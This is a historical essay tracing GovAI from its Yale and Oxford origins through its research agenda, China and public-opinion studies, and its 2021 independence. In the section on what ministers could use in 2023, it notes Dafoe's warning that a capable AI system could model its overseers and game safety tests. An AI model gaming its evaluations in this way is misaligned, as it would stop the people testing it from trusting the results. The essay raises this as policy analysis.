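# The Centre for the Governance of AI, from Oxford to the UK's 2023 frontier AI policy

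## 2016 to 2018: a Yale research group becomes an Oxford centre

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research organisation that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence. In 2023 the UK government set up a taskforce on the most capable AI models, and on 1 and 2 November it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. GovAI had by then been independent for two years, but it had developed at the University of Oxford, in an institute that a philosopher had founded to study humanity's long-term future.

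### The Future of Humanity Institute and its turn to AI

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with money from the James Martin 21st Century School at Oxford. It was planned to last three years but ran until 2024. Bostrom gathered philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study questions about human civilisation as a whole, and he tried to shield them from the usual academic pressure to choose topics with an established track record. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), when it closed. He concedes that his account is neither unbiased nor complete, which makes his judgements of the institute's success less reliable, but it is a good source for names, dates and sums.

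In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their work concerned the ethics of using technology to enhance human abilities. They also studied existential risks, dangers that could drive humanity to extinction or destroy its long-term potential. AI was one of several such dangers they studied until 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller. In it, Bostrom warns that high intelligence does not guarantee good aims, so a machine could be extremely capable of achieving goals that are ruinous for people. While he was writing, FHI hired its first two researchers on the technical side of AI safety, and in January 2011 Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded company DeepMind, spoke at one of its conferences.

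Even if engineers learn to build a safe system, someone must still ensure that companies and armies use the safe method when a rival could finish first by skipping it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a formal model of this problem in which competing projects trade off safety against capability. If the winner takes everything, the competitors may have reason to choose speed over caution. Bostrom's *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (2017) distinguishes the control problem, which is for engineers to solve, from the governance problem, which is for everyone else.

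Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who built GovAI, described the governance problem in a December 2017 talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, as "the problem of devising global norms, policies, and institutions" that would best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. The field of AI governance is somewhat wider and covers the norms, laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use both existing and future AI systems.

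Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy both recur throughout GovAI's history. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good. Some of them give priority to risks from advanced AI, reasoning that a catastrophe would affect everyone, including later generations, while very few people work on preventing one. FHI was close to the movement and ran a joint project with the Centre for Effective Altruism on how to rank policy priorities. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was a US grant-maker with risks from advanced AI among its focus areas. It became FHI's most important funder, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, whereas the Martin School's first grants had totalled £1.3 million from 2006 to 2012. Sandberg adds that FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 money, because the Faculty of Philosophy had little administrative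 capacity for hiring and later froze it.

### Three names in three years

Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale when he started the Global Politics of AI Research Group there in 2016. He already had ties to Oxford, where FHI published his paper with Bostrom and Flynn, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, that same year. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totalling $299,320, for Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI. The money was to cover two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences, and Dafoe's salary and relocation costs for a stay at FHI over the following year. A later gift of £323,646, which Open Philanthropy valued at about $430,000, went to Oxford for the same work, also led by Dafoe. The three gifts total roughly $729,000, a large sum for one assistant professor's research topic.

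FHI announced the Governance of AI Program in its bulletin for the last quarter of 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) described the programme's aim as steering the development of AI "toward the common good" through research and policy work. Its staff would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity but would spend most of their effort on future, more advanced systems. The programme grew out of both Dafoe's Yale group and Oxford's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which Bostrom directed. Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, calls the programme the main research effort to come out of that centre. Creighton dates the centre's founding to 2015, whereas Sandberg dates it to 2016.

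The group last changed its name in 2018, when it became the "Center for the Governance of AI". In its first annual report, GovAI (2018) explained that it chose the name partly to signal its past and planned growth. The Centre's legal status did not change, and it remained part of FHI, with five full-time researchers, one and a half project-manager posts, and a circle of affiliates at places such as Yale and ETH Zurich. These staff numbers come from GovAI alone, though nothing in Sandberg's history conflicts with them.

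GovAI therefore has two founding dates. On its website, it gives 2018 as the year of its founding and treats the Yale group and the Oxford programme as predecessors. In its latest annual report, from early 2026, it dates its founding to ten years earlier, which must refer to the Yale group. Both dates are defensible, since Dafoe led the work under every name. The later date suits a history of the institution, and the earlier one a history of its people, who account for most of the links to the UK's 2023 policy.

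### The early members and their subjects

Sandberg's history includes a photograph of the programme's early circle, captioned with nine names: Tanya Singh, Ben Garfinkel, Nick Bostrom, Baobao Zhang, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung, Allan Dafoe, Roxanne Heston and Laura Pomarius. Not all of them were researchers; Sandberg elsewhere includes Singh among the administrators who kept the institute running.

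Garfinkel, who now leads GovAI, studied how technologies affect the balance of power. In slides for a January 2019 conference, Dafoe (2019) credited him with a study of the political implications of cryptography and with joint work with Dafoe on the strategic properties of AI. The two also wrote *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a paper on whether attackers or defenders gain as both sides put more resources into a conflict.

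Flynn held a law degree from Yale and first came to FHI as a volunteer helping with the most basic office tasks. Brookings' *Carrick Flynn* lists him as the Centre's founding Assistant Director. He also co-wrote work on policy for superintelligent AI with Bostrom and Dafoe. The three considered what policymakers should weigh differently if machines came to outperform people in all areas.

Jade Leung, a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford, studied how governments and private firms relate to each other. She argued that any plan for governing AI had to consider companies from the start, because they were the only prominent actors that had declared an ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. By the end of 2018 she was also sharing the project manager's work with Markus Anderljung. She later joined the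 British government's AI team.

Jeffrey Ding, who studied China, compared the Chinese government's AI strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (March 2018). He also related the strategy to the hardware, data and scientists that AI development depends on, and built an index for comparing the AI potential of different countries. Sandberg credits the report with correcting several common misconceptions about competition between the United States and China. Ding also ran ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translations from Chinese writers on AI policy.

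Zhang worked on surveys, including a large one of machine-learning researchers about when AI would overtake people. The 2018 annual report also names Miles Brundage, who was first author of a report on malicious uses of AI, Remco Zwetsloot, who compiled a syllabus on AI and international security, and Matthijs Maas, who wrote on accidents and on the weaknesses that turn a hazard into a catastrophe.

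The division of labour matches a plan that Dafoe had put to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) lists four workstreams for the $276,000 grant: Chinese AI research and policy thought, relations between governments and AI firms, ways to verify agreements on AI, and the strategic properties of AI systems. Ding, Leung and Garfinkel plainly took three of these, but none of the 2018 publications deals as clearly with verification. Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance*, published the same year, covered a much wider range of topics.

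### A premise that looked speculative

Garfinkel writes in his director's note to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the founders started from the premise that progress in AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades. This was speculative at the time. The most impressive systems "were more or less toys", he writes. DeepMind had built programs that could beat the best human players at Go and at certain Atari games, but these had almost no practical use. Nobody knew whether progress would continue, or whether it would ever have effects outside the laboratory.

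Documents from the period support Garfinkel's account, though an organisation's memory of its own foresight should generally be treated with some suspicion. In slides from January 2017, Bostrom drew a lesson about speed from the same Go matches, quoting a player who had expected to beat DeepMind's program by a near landslide and was speechless after losing to it. Later that year, Dafoe told an effective altruism conference in Boston that superhuman AI "in strategically relevant domains" was likely within several decades, that some experts thought it likely within two, and that it could destabilise international politics and even threaten human survival.

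The argument for starting work in 2016 required only a risk that attention could reduce, not certainty about any of this. In his December 2017 talk, Dafoe complained that people took attention to a risk as a sign that the speaker thought the risk probable, or thought the technology bad on balance. His grant application cited a recent survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at one in twenty or more. If very few people are studying how to avoid such an outcome, even a small group might make a difference.

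Experts disagreed about how soon human-level AI might arrive. At a parliamentary hearing in May 2016 Nick Jennings, a computer scientist who spoke for a Royal Society working group, called general AI of the kind seen in films "an extremely long way away". An FHI researcher at the same hearing cited surveys in which the average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050. Jennings also wanted public discussion to start straight away, which narrowed the gap between them, but someone who shared his view of the timing had much less reason to fund research on the politics of superintelligence.

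GovAI's own staff admitted a second weakness. When Jolene Creighton interviewed Leung for the Future of Life Institute's website in August 2018, Leung said, "We don't have sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". She explained that most of the work was still framing the questions. The admission is more credible because Creighton's article is friendly to GovAI and the institute that published it also funded GovAI. Whatever reached British officials in 2023 was therefore not a set of proposals that the Centre had ready in 2018.

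### First contacts with officials and parliaments

People at FHI were talking to public bodies before the Oxford programme existed. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations on 7 October 2015 about the emergence of AI and international security. On 24 May 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The committee also had joint written evidence from FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that Cotton-Barratt cited the surveys of experts and said the UK was "world-leading" in research on the long-term effects of AI. He advised legislators not to try to settle the long-term questions yet, but to check that any rules they wrote for the next few years would survive radical improvements in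 the technology.

Bostrom was one of three witnesses when the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence opened its inquiry on 10 October 2017. The chairman asked about the biggest opportunities and risks over the coming decade, and Bostrom kept to that period. The committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records him discussing better search engines and advertising, self-driving cars, facial recognition in China and autonomous weapons. Dame Wendy Hall, a fellow witness, remarked that most of his examples were negative. The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, noted afterwards that FHI's written evidence, unlike Bostrom's testimony, explicitly addressed long-term AI safety. It urged the Lords to accept the institute's offer to help with policy.

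He also spoke on how to make AI safe at a joint meeting of two all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs), informal bodies of MPs and peers with a shared interest. The meeting was probably in July 2018. The APPG for Future Generations' page *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* dates it to 19 July 2017, but in July 2018 Bryson, whom the group lists as a speaker alongside Bostrom, published what seems to be her speech from that evening (Bryson, 2018).

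Dafoe's best-documented appearance was in Brussels, at a hearing on AI and security held by the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. *Tim Sweijs at the European Parliament SEDE Public Hearing* dates the hearing to 10 October 2018, and *Public Hearing Artificial Intelligence and Its Future Impact on Security* lists Dafoe on the panel about regulating AI in defence. Both come from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), whose research director also spoke, so the evidence for this contact does not depend on GovAI.

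The Center for the Governance of AI's *About us* claims that its researchers had spoken "at events involving" the German Federal Foreign Office, the European Commission, the European Parliament, the House of Lords and the US Congress, among others. It gives no dates, names or topics, and an event can involve a ministry without any officials attending the talk. Sandberg's list of FHI staff whom Parliament invited to speak has eight names, including Dafoe's, but no dates either. Every dated British contact before 2019 involved Bostrom or Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom was about to become, or had just become, co-director of the Governance of AI Program when he appeared before the Lords, but he introduced himself as the head of FHI. In these years FHI had a modest record of contact with Westminster, and the Centre by itself had hardly any that an outsider could check.

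### Five kinds of link to the events of 2023

It is a big step from a few hearings to a government taskforce. GovAI could be connected to the British decisions of 2023 in five ways: through people the government hired, people it borrowed, advice officials received, ideas that reappear in official texts, and funders GovAI shared with others who had a say. Some of these links can prove much more than others.

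An official announcement is enough to show that someone from GovAI's circle held a post and when she started, but not that GovAI put her there or that she took its views with her. Garfinkel himself describes expertise inside government bodies as scarce, and a government in a hurry for AI specialists will recruit from the few places that have them, whichever ideas it favours. The order of events also matters, because a person who arrives after a decision did not cause it.

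A secondment is a temporary loan of staff that both organisations must agree to, and the person normally goes back. It is therefore better evidence of an institutional relationship than a hire is, but it does not show what the person did. Sandberg mentions several junior FHI researchers who went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy. He does not name them or their departments, and a seconded adviser's memos seldom become public.

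The transcript of a hearing proves what advice officials heard, but not whether it changed anything. If a later government wrote flexible rules for AI, it might have got the idea from Cotton-Barratt in 2016, got it from another witness, or come up with it independently. Good evidence of influence would be an official's statement that the advice altered a decision, or a draft that changed after the meeting. Where the adviser is the only source, as with the Centre's list of events, even the content of the advice is uncertain.

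Anyone can look for GovAI's influence in published documents. If a proposal appears in a GovAI paper and a year later in a government document, the dates rule out the possibility that GovAI took it from that document. A citation or a distinctive phrase makes it likely that the government borrowed from GovAI. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because officials who watch the same technology can reach the same conclusion unaided. FHI also wrote its 2016 evidence to the Commons with three other organisations, so no one could tell which of the four was the source of a similar idea in a later document.

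Grant-makers such as Open Philanthropy publish their grants, so shared funders are a matter of record. Sharing a funder does not prove that the funder dictated what either organisation said. In GovAI's case, the group's interest in the subject came before the money, since Dafoe's group dates from 2016 and the gifts to Yale from 2017. But a minister who hears the same recommendation from several organisations with one main funder has less independent confirmation than if they were funded separately.

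## 2018 to 2021: the research agenda and its first results

Dafoe finished the first draft of his research agenda in July 2017 and published version 1.0 in August 2018. He was still working on it when he told the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that his group had almost a dozen people. The finished agenda, *AI Governance*, is 53 pages long and contains far more questions than a group of that size could answer.

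Dafoe wrote the agenda for newcomers, and in the preface he warned them to expect a "firehose" of questions and no strong advice about which to take up first. He concentrated on extreme risks because he thought markets were less likely to deal with them, and because his main readers already gave these risks priority. He was writing for many effective altruists, and less for officials who wanted help with immediate problems.

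### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe divided the field into three clusters, which he compared to parts of building a new city. The *technical landscape* is like knowing the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* is like understanding what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might harm one another. *Ideal governance* is like drawing a master plan that they could all accept.

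The technical landscape covers what AI systems can do, what they may soon do, and how safely people can build them. Dafoe named five inputs to progress: compute (computing power), talent, data, insight and money. He asked whether researchers could measure these for each country and company well enough to forecast further progress. He cited an estimate by two OpenAI researchers that the compute used to train leading systems had been doubling every three and a half months for five years.

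Dafoe also wanted to know whether AI progress might jump. In a footnote, he wrote progress as a function of three inputs, f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), so that the scarcest input limits it. If Y and Z are already at 1, progress jumps from 0 to 1 when X does. For example, if X is a better algorithm and Y is the world's stock of computers, one good idea could put many idle computers to work, with little warning for governments. Dafoe called such an unused supply an overhang. He contrasted this with most technologies, which have advanced gradually and unevenly. If AI does the same, some powerful capabilities will arrive long before others.

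The safety questions depend on how much it costs to prevent a catastrophe. Dafoe classed the problem as easy if prevention adds 1 to 10% to the cost of developing a system. At 10 to 100%, a great deal depends on whether companies have a reason to pay. Above 100%, he compared the task to a moon landing without a single test launch. He did not choose between these views, one of which was "we don't know". Much of the rest of the agenda depends on the answer. Ordinary regulation can probably enforce a cheap precaution, but one that doubles the cost of development would intensify the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled.

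AI politics concerns the people and institutions that compete over the technology. Within a country, cheap surveillance and autonomous weapons might let a dictator repress the population without his officers' consent. In the world economy, a few firms might capture most of the profit, and governments might respond with what Dafoe called AI nationalism, spending heavily to support their own companies. On international security, he asked what could start a race between states, how dangerous it would be, and how anyone could stop it.

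He also asked how public opinion might force a government to act. His example was Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. American intelligence knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the satellite was unimportant. Within months, the country nevertheless changed its technology policy and founded the research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe suggested studying in advance which events might prompt a similar change in AI policy.

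Ideal governance is about what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out which values different societies share, which institutions could protect those values, and how to describe the gains from cooperation clearly enough that fighting over relative shares would seem foolish. He saw a tension between security and autonomy. Security might require central control over AI development or close surveillance of every project, but a tyrant would want to seize any institution strong enough to stop a dangerous project. He admitted that this cluster was the least developed, both in his document and in the field.

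None of the clusters covers what a minister should do next. In his December 2017 talk, Dafoe had asked, under the third heading, which options for global governance were available, but the agenda emphasized ideal governance. He seems to have noticed the gap by January 2019, when his slides included a fourth cluster, Policy, for turning long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions".

### The risks, the expected pace and the role of states

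Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe. AI could make totalitarian rule robust by giving leaders lie detection, persuasion and surveillance that no opposition could escape. It could cause a war between great powers by rewarding whoever strikes first or by speeding up a crisis beyond what people can manage. Systems broadly more capable than humans could cause extinction if their aims did not match human ones, a danger Bostrom had described in *Superintelligence*. Even without these disasters, people could gradually lose what they care about if every country and company had to sacrifice its own values to keep up with its rivals.

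Only the danger of mismatched aims depends on engineers failing to control a machine. Dafoe distinguished accident risks, which come from a single system, from systemic risks, which come from many actors competing. He thought people neglected systemic risks. In his example, AI could raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear war even without misuse or malfunction, because it could upset the balance between nuclear powers faster than they could adapt.

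Dafoe wrote that experts saw a chance of about 10% within a decade, and about 25% within two, that AI would transform welfare, wealth or power as deeply as nuclear weapons or even the industrial revolution had. His footnote cites a survey question about a stricter condition, AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. Less capable AI could be enough for such a transformation, so the survey implied higher odds than Dafoe gave. He had limited trust in the survey because the respondents were not experienced forecasters, but he thought that more careful methods gave a similar answer.

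Dafoe imagined a leading laboratory realising, one year from the time of writing, that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. He asked who the laboratory should tell and what those people should do, and he wanted research on AI governance to prepare people for such a moment.

Dafoe gave states the largest role, although companies and universities then did the research, much of it in the open. He expected that governments might try to control or close the research once they saw AI as a military asset, and he asked when they should step in and with what legal tools. If a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, he argued, leaders should arguably prevent their capabilities from spreading. He was thinking of great powers, above all the United States and China. He discussed smaller countries mostly in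 the economic chapter, where he wondered whether a country like Canada could keep the returns on its investment or would lose its talent to Silicon Valley.

### China's strategy and an index of AI power

The first large piece of research came out before the agenda. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) used his own translations of Chinese policy texts to argue against four common beliefs: that China's AI planning began with the national plan of July 2017, that Beijing directed all of it, that China was winning an arms race, and that hardly anyone there discussed safety or ethics.

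Ding tested the claim about winning with his AI Potential Index. He chose one or more measurable proxies for each of four drivers of AI development, expressed each proxy as a country's percentage share of the world total, and averaged the shares within each driver and then across all four.

| Driver | Stand-ins | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding of firms making one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
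| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at one leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | Number of AI firms; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

On Ding's index, China had about half the capability of the United States. A senior manager at the Chinese search company Baidu had argued that data would outweigh everything else, so Ding used the index to test how heavily data would have to be weighted for the two countries to draw level. It would have to count for more than four times as much as each of the other drivers, and his own figures put the break-even point at about 5.2 times.

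Ding called the index a first cut, and some of its parts are weak. The number of mobile phone users is a poor measure of the quality of a country's data. China's share of start-up funding rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, and using the 2016 figure lowers China's score from 17 to 14. The United States is still ahead with either figure, but a government could not use the index to judge how quickly the gap was closing.

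On safety, he noted that only one of the more than 150 people at a well-known 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, worked at a Chinese institution. But a book published that November by the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, included a chapter that discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations". The book also presented leadership in AI ethics as a way for China to gain a strategic advantage. Other Chinese experts dismissed calls for regulation.

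MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* later reported Ding's view that the anxiety over China's plans might be overblown, and that he had given his perspective to a US congressional commission on trade and security with China. This is good independent evidence that the research reached American officials, but not that it reached British ones.

### What the public and the researchers thought

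GovAI had the polling firm YouGov survey 2,000 American adults about AI between 6 and 14 June 2018. GovAI registered its analysis plan beforehand, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* that more Americans supported than opposed developing AI. Support was higher among people who were wealthy, educated, male or experienced with technology. An overwhelming majority thought that AI and robots needed careful management.

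Zhang and Dafoe then asked about 13 specific governance challenges. Each respondent saw five, chosen at random and in random order, so each challenge received about 770 answers. Respondents judged how likely each one was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, in the United States and around the world. Zhang and Dafoe reported that Americans gave priority to data privacy, AI-enhanced cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation. These issues are closer to daily life than most of those in Dafoe's agenda, although the agenda also covered surveillance.

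*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a conference version of the study by Zhang and Dafoe, examined trust in governments, companies and mixed bodies to develop and manage AI. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that 41% of respondents had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in technology companies, against 26% for the federal government. A regulator might take this as a warning, though opinions about a technology that few respondents had knowingly used can change quickly. The fieldwork took place more than four years before ChatGPT's release and included no British respondents. GovAI planned to survey Europe and China next. It returned to the subject in *What does the public think about AI* (2025), a review published more than a year after the Bletchley summit.

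Zhang, Markus Anderljung and four colleagues put similar questions to AI researchers. According to GovAI's annual report for 2021, 524 researchers who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences responded, and the team compared their answers with a 2016 survey of researchers and the 2018 survey of the American public. A strong majority wanted safety research to have higher priority and wanted institutions to review papers for possible harms before publication. Researchers trusted international and scientific organisations more than companies or armed forces. People who answer a survey on ethics may care more about ethics than their colleagues do, so the majorities are probably smaller in the field as a whole. The group also asked the respondents where they would like to live and work, which would interest governments that wanted to recruit them.

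### Promises, publication and cooperation

Other work turned individual questions from the agenda into proposals. Dafoe had suggested that it might be easier to arrange to share future wealth while nobody knew who would own it. Cullen O'Keefe and several GovAI colleagues developed this idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). The paper proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if they ever grew so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them.

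A company might agree to the clause because the expected cost is small. If it sees a 1% chance of having to pay £10 billion in 25 years' time, the expected payment is £100 million, which is worth about £9 million today at a discount rate of 10% a year. For a large company that is a modest price for public goodwill. But the promise is cheap because the payment is remote, and a company that became so rich would have the motive and the lawyers to escape it. A government could also tax such profits, so the clause is most useful where no single government can do that fairly, for instance when the profits arise in one country and the losses in many others.

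The agenda also included the question of whether AI research should remain open, which Toby Shevlane and Dafoe took up in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). In computer security, experts often favour publishing a flaw because the software's owner can then repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that this reasoning does not automatically apply to AI. Attackers and defenders both learn from a published result, so which side benefits more depends on whether the attacker would have found it anyway, whether each side can use it, and whether a defence exists. Developers can patch software within days, for example, but they have no similar fix for the public's readiness to believe forged videos. Shevlane and Dafoe offered a way to assess each case rather than a general rule, which left the decision with whoever held the research. GovAI returned to the problem in its later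 work on structured access, meaning controlled use of a model without its release.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Dafoe wrote with researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere, addressed computer scientists. It took up the agenda's hope that AI might help people find agreements, settle disputes and keep promises. Dafoe and his co-authors sorted the problems by the abilities that cooperation requires: understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. In a commentary in *Nature* the next year, Dafoe and another group of co-authors urged scientists to think of AI as deeply social. According to GovAI, the original paper led to a $15 million foundation for the study of cooperative intelligence. If so, it is the clearest case in these years of a GovAI paper changing what other people did, though those people were funders and academics.

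### The Baruch Plan and the support for international control

Dafoe's agenda described four models of an international body for AI. The weakest would only set safety standards, which he thought almost certainly worth pursuing. A stronger one would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Trade Organization do in their fields. A third, stronger still, could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would itself control the dangerous technology. Governments had once considered this model for nuclear energy, and Dafoe asked what could be learned from their failure.

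He and the historian Waqar Zaidi answered in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951. In March 1946 a group of American officials and advisers proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from the uranium mines onwards, and leave harmless work to individual countries. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June, adding penalties that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In late December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet support, it could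 not pass the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe concluded, in the summary that GovAI published, that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when people face an existentially dangerous technology, "but this support can be tenuous and cynical". Such broad support is striking because a plan to take uranium mines out of national hands would normally seem hopeless. But the order of the steps shows how little some supporters had at stake. Washington offered to disarm last, after others had opened their mines and laboratories, and if the offer failed it would still have the only bombs in the world. A state in that position could gain credit for a generous proposal and be relieved when a rival turned it down, though historians disagree about how sincerely Washington made the offer.

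Dafoe's agenda also listed conditions that make such agreements more likely: a strong shared interest, trust, a common idea of what compliance means, quick and public verification, little danger if the other side cheats, and little temptation to cheat. In 1946 there was arguably a shared interest in avoiding nuclear war, but almost none of the other conditions held. Dafoe thought AI met the last four conditions poorly. He was more hopeful about shared interest, if states came to see the danger of an unrestricted race, and about trust, because China and the West had a relatively cooperative relationship in 2018. By 2023 that relationship was considerably worse. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

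Zaidi and Dafoe's study became topical in the spring of 2023, when the leaders of OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General supported an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. A government that had read the study would have known not to treat public support as a commitment. It would have asked what each supporter would have to give up, and when, and whether they would still agree if relations with their rivals got worse.

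The failed 1946 negotiations over international control of nuclear weapons offered Britain only limited guidance on AI policy in 2023. Inspectors can count uranium mines and reactors, but anyone who obtains a copy of a trained AI model can hide it on a disk, so the history does not show what an inspector of AI should inspect. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1946, whereas private companies held the leading AI models in 2023. Unlike Truman, Britain had no monopoly to offer, and it was trying to start a conversation between governments, for which a plan of total control is a poor guide. One failed negotiation also cannot show whether a more modest proposal would have succeeded.

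### What a minister could use in 2023

In 2023, British ministers had to decide who would test the newest models and with what access, what they could ask of companies without legislation, whether to invite China to a summit, and what governments with opposing interests could sign. Dafoe's agenda is relevant to most of these questions, but it is more useful for the international ones than the domestic ones.

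The research on China was the most directly useful. A minister under pressure to leave China out of a summit could find evidence in Ding's report that some Chinese researchers took safety seriously, and a warning that they also saw safety as an area of competition. But the evidence was five years old and concerned scholars and company researchers more than the officials who would attend.

Dafoe had asked how far outsiders would be able to observe whether a system was safe. He had also warned that tests might not be enough, because a sufficiently capable system could model its overseers and game the test. Both points apply directly to a government that wants to examine other people's models, but none of the studies from these years supplied a method for doing so. Even after the summit, *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research for AI governance, reported that rules in the European Union,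 the United States and China sometimes depended on techniques that were not yet feasible. GovAI, whose staff were largely social scientists, could hardly have developed the missing methods alone, but the government's taskforce had to work without them.

The Windfall Clause and the voluntary commitments that governments sought from AI developers in 2023 both rely on companies making promises that no one can yet compel. But the clause is about dividing profits, and ministers wanted promises about safety, so the resemblance is too general to suggest that officials borrowed the idea.

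The agenda is least useful on Britain's own position. Its questions about security concern great powers, so a middle-sized country with a strong research base but few of the leading companies would have had to work out for itself what it could achieve by hosting a meeting or building a testing body. Dafoe's remarks on Sputnik proved more accurate, since public alarm about ChatGPT and its successors did push AI up the political agenda within months. He had asked how governments should handle such a moment, but the surveys did not answer that question for Britain.

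The work probably had more effect through the people it trained than through its conclusions. Dafoe's sections on international security and ideal governance became the reading for the fourth week of a course on AI governance, so students could enter the field through his questions. Someone who had spent a few months on those questions would have recognised the problems of 2023 sooner than a generalist civil servant. The field remained hard to survey. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from November 2023, the month of the summit, still aimed to help "disentangle and consolidate" it.

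In 2019 GovAI described its research as "foundational to the field" and gave the mapping of important considerations as an example. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted Ding's hope that his report would be a "foundational document". Such work is more useful to researchers than to policymakers, and by 2021 GovAI's leaders wanted to change that. In that year's annual report, Garfinkel wrote that GovAI hoped to expand its policy work and "help bridge the gap between AI governance research and policy".

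## 2021: leaving the University of Oxford

GovAI had already left Oxford when Garfinkel wrote that. It left in 2021, after Dafoe had the chance to work at DeepMind, so it was no longer part of FHI when the university closed the institute in 2024. But the DeepMind job gave critics a reason to ask how freely GovAI could write about AI companies.

### The offer from DeepMind

A senior role was open to Dafoe at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, but the university told GovAI that he could not combine it with his Oxford appointment. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on that appointment, so the Centre would lose its official place in the university if he took the job. GovAI explained this on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, when it announced that it would become an independent non-profit. At the time, it had a placeholder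 website and a mailing list, and was still forming a board and raising money.

Instead of the Centre becoming independent, Dafoe could have turned the job down, or someone else could have taken over the Centre at Oxford. GovAI did not explain why it ruled out a successor, but 2021 was a bad year to look for one because the Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, had stopped the institute from hiring in 2020.

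GovAI's leaders had considered a non-profit even before Dafoe's job offer, because they expected much less administration and more room for new activities. In addition, most of GovAI's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so an Oxford centre no longer matched the group it served. The announcement called this group the "longtermist AI governance community". Longtermists hold that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, and GovAI was still speaking mainly to them rather than to officials.

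Sandberg instead writes in his history that GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the faculty's administration had imposed. He does not mention DeepMind when explaining the departure. Circumstances may have shaped both accounts. In 2021 several FHI staff still needed the university's approval to join the new organisation, so GovAI had good reason not to criticise the faculty in public. Sandberg was writing as the university closed his institute.

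The two accounts are compatible. The DeepMind job explains why GovAI left in 2021, and the restrictions help to explain why it did not try harder to stay. The announcement is better evidence of the immediate cause because the people making the decision wrote it at the time.

### An organisation with a borrowed legal identity

GovAI relaunched in late 2021 with Garfinkel as acting director. He had been a founding member of the Yale group and had worked with Dafoe for five years. Dafoe became president, advising the organisation and joining some of its research while he led DeepMind's team on long-term AI strategy and governance. The earlier announcement had described him as a co-leader, so GovAI had reduced his role before the relaunch.

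The core team had eight other members, who worked on policy, economics, surveys and the mathematical modelling of strategy. GovAI also listed 18 affiliates, including Leung, Ding, Flynn and Brundage. It promised to keep its main activities, including a fellowship for junior researchers, and to treat the next two years as an experiment in which it might drop whatever did not work. It was also looking for a chief of staff to take over many of the director's tasks.

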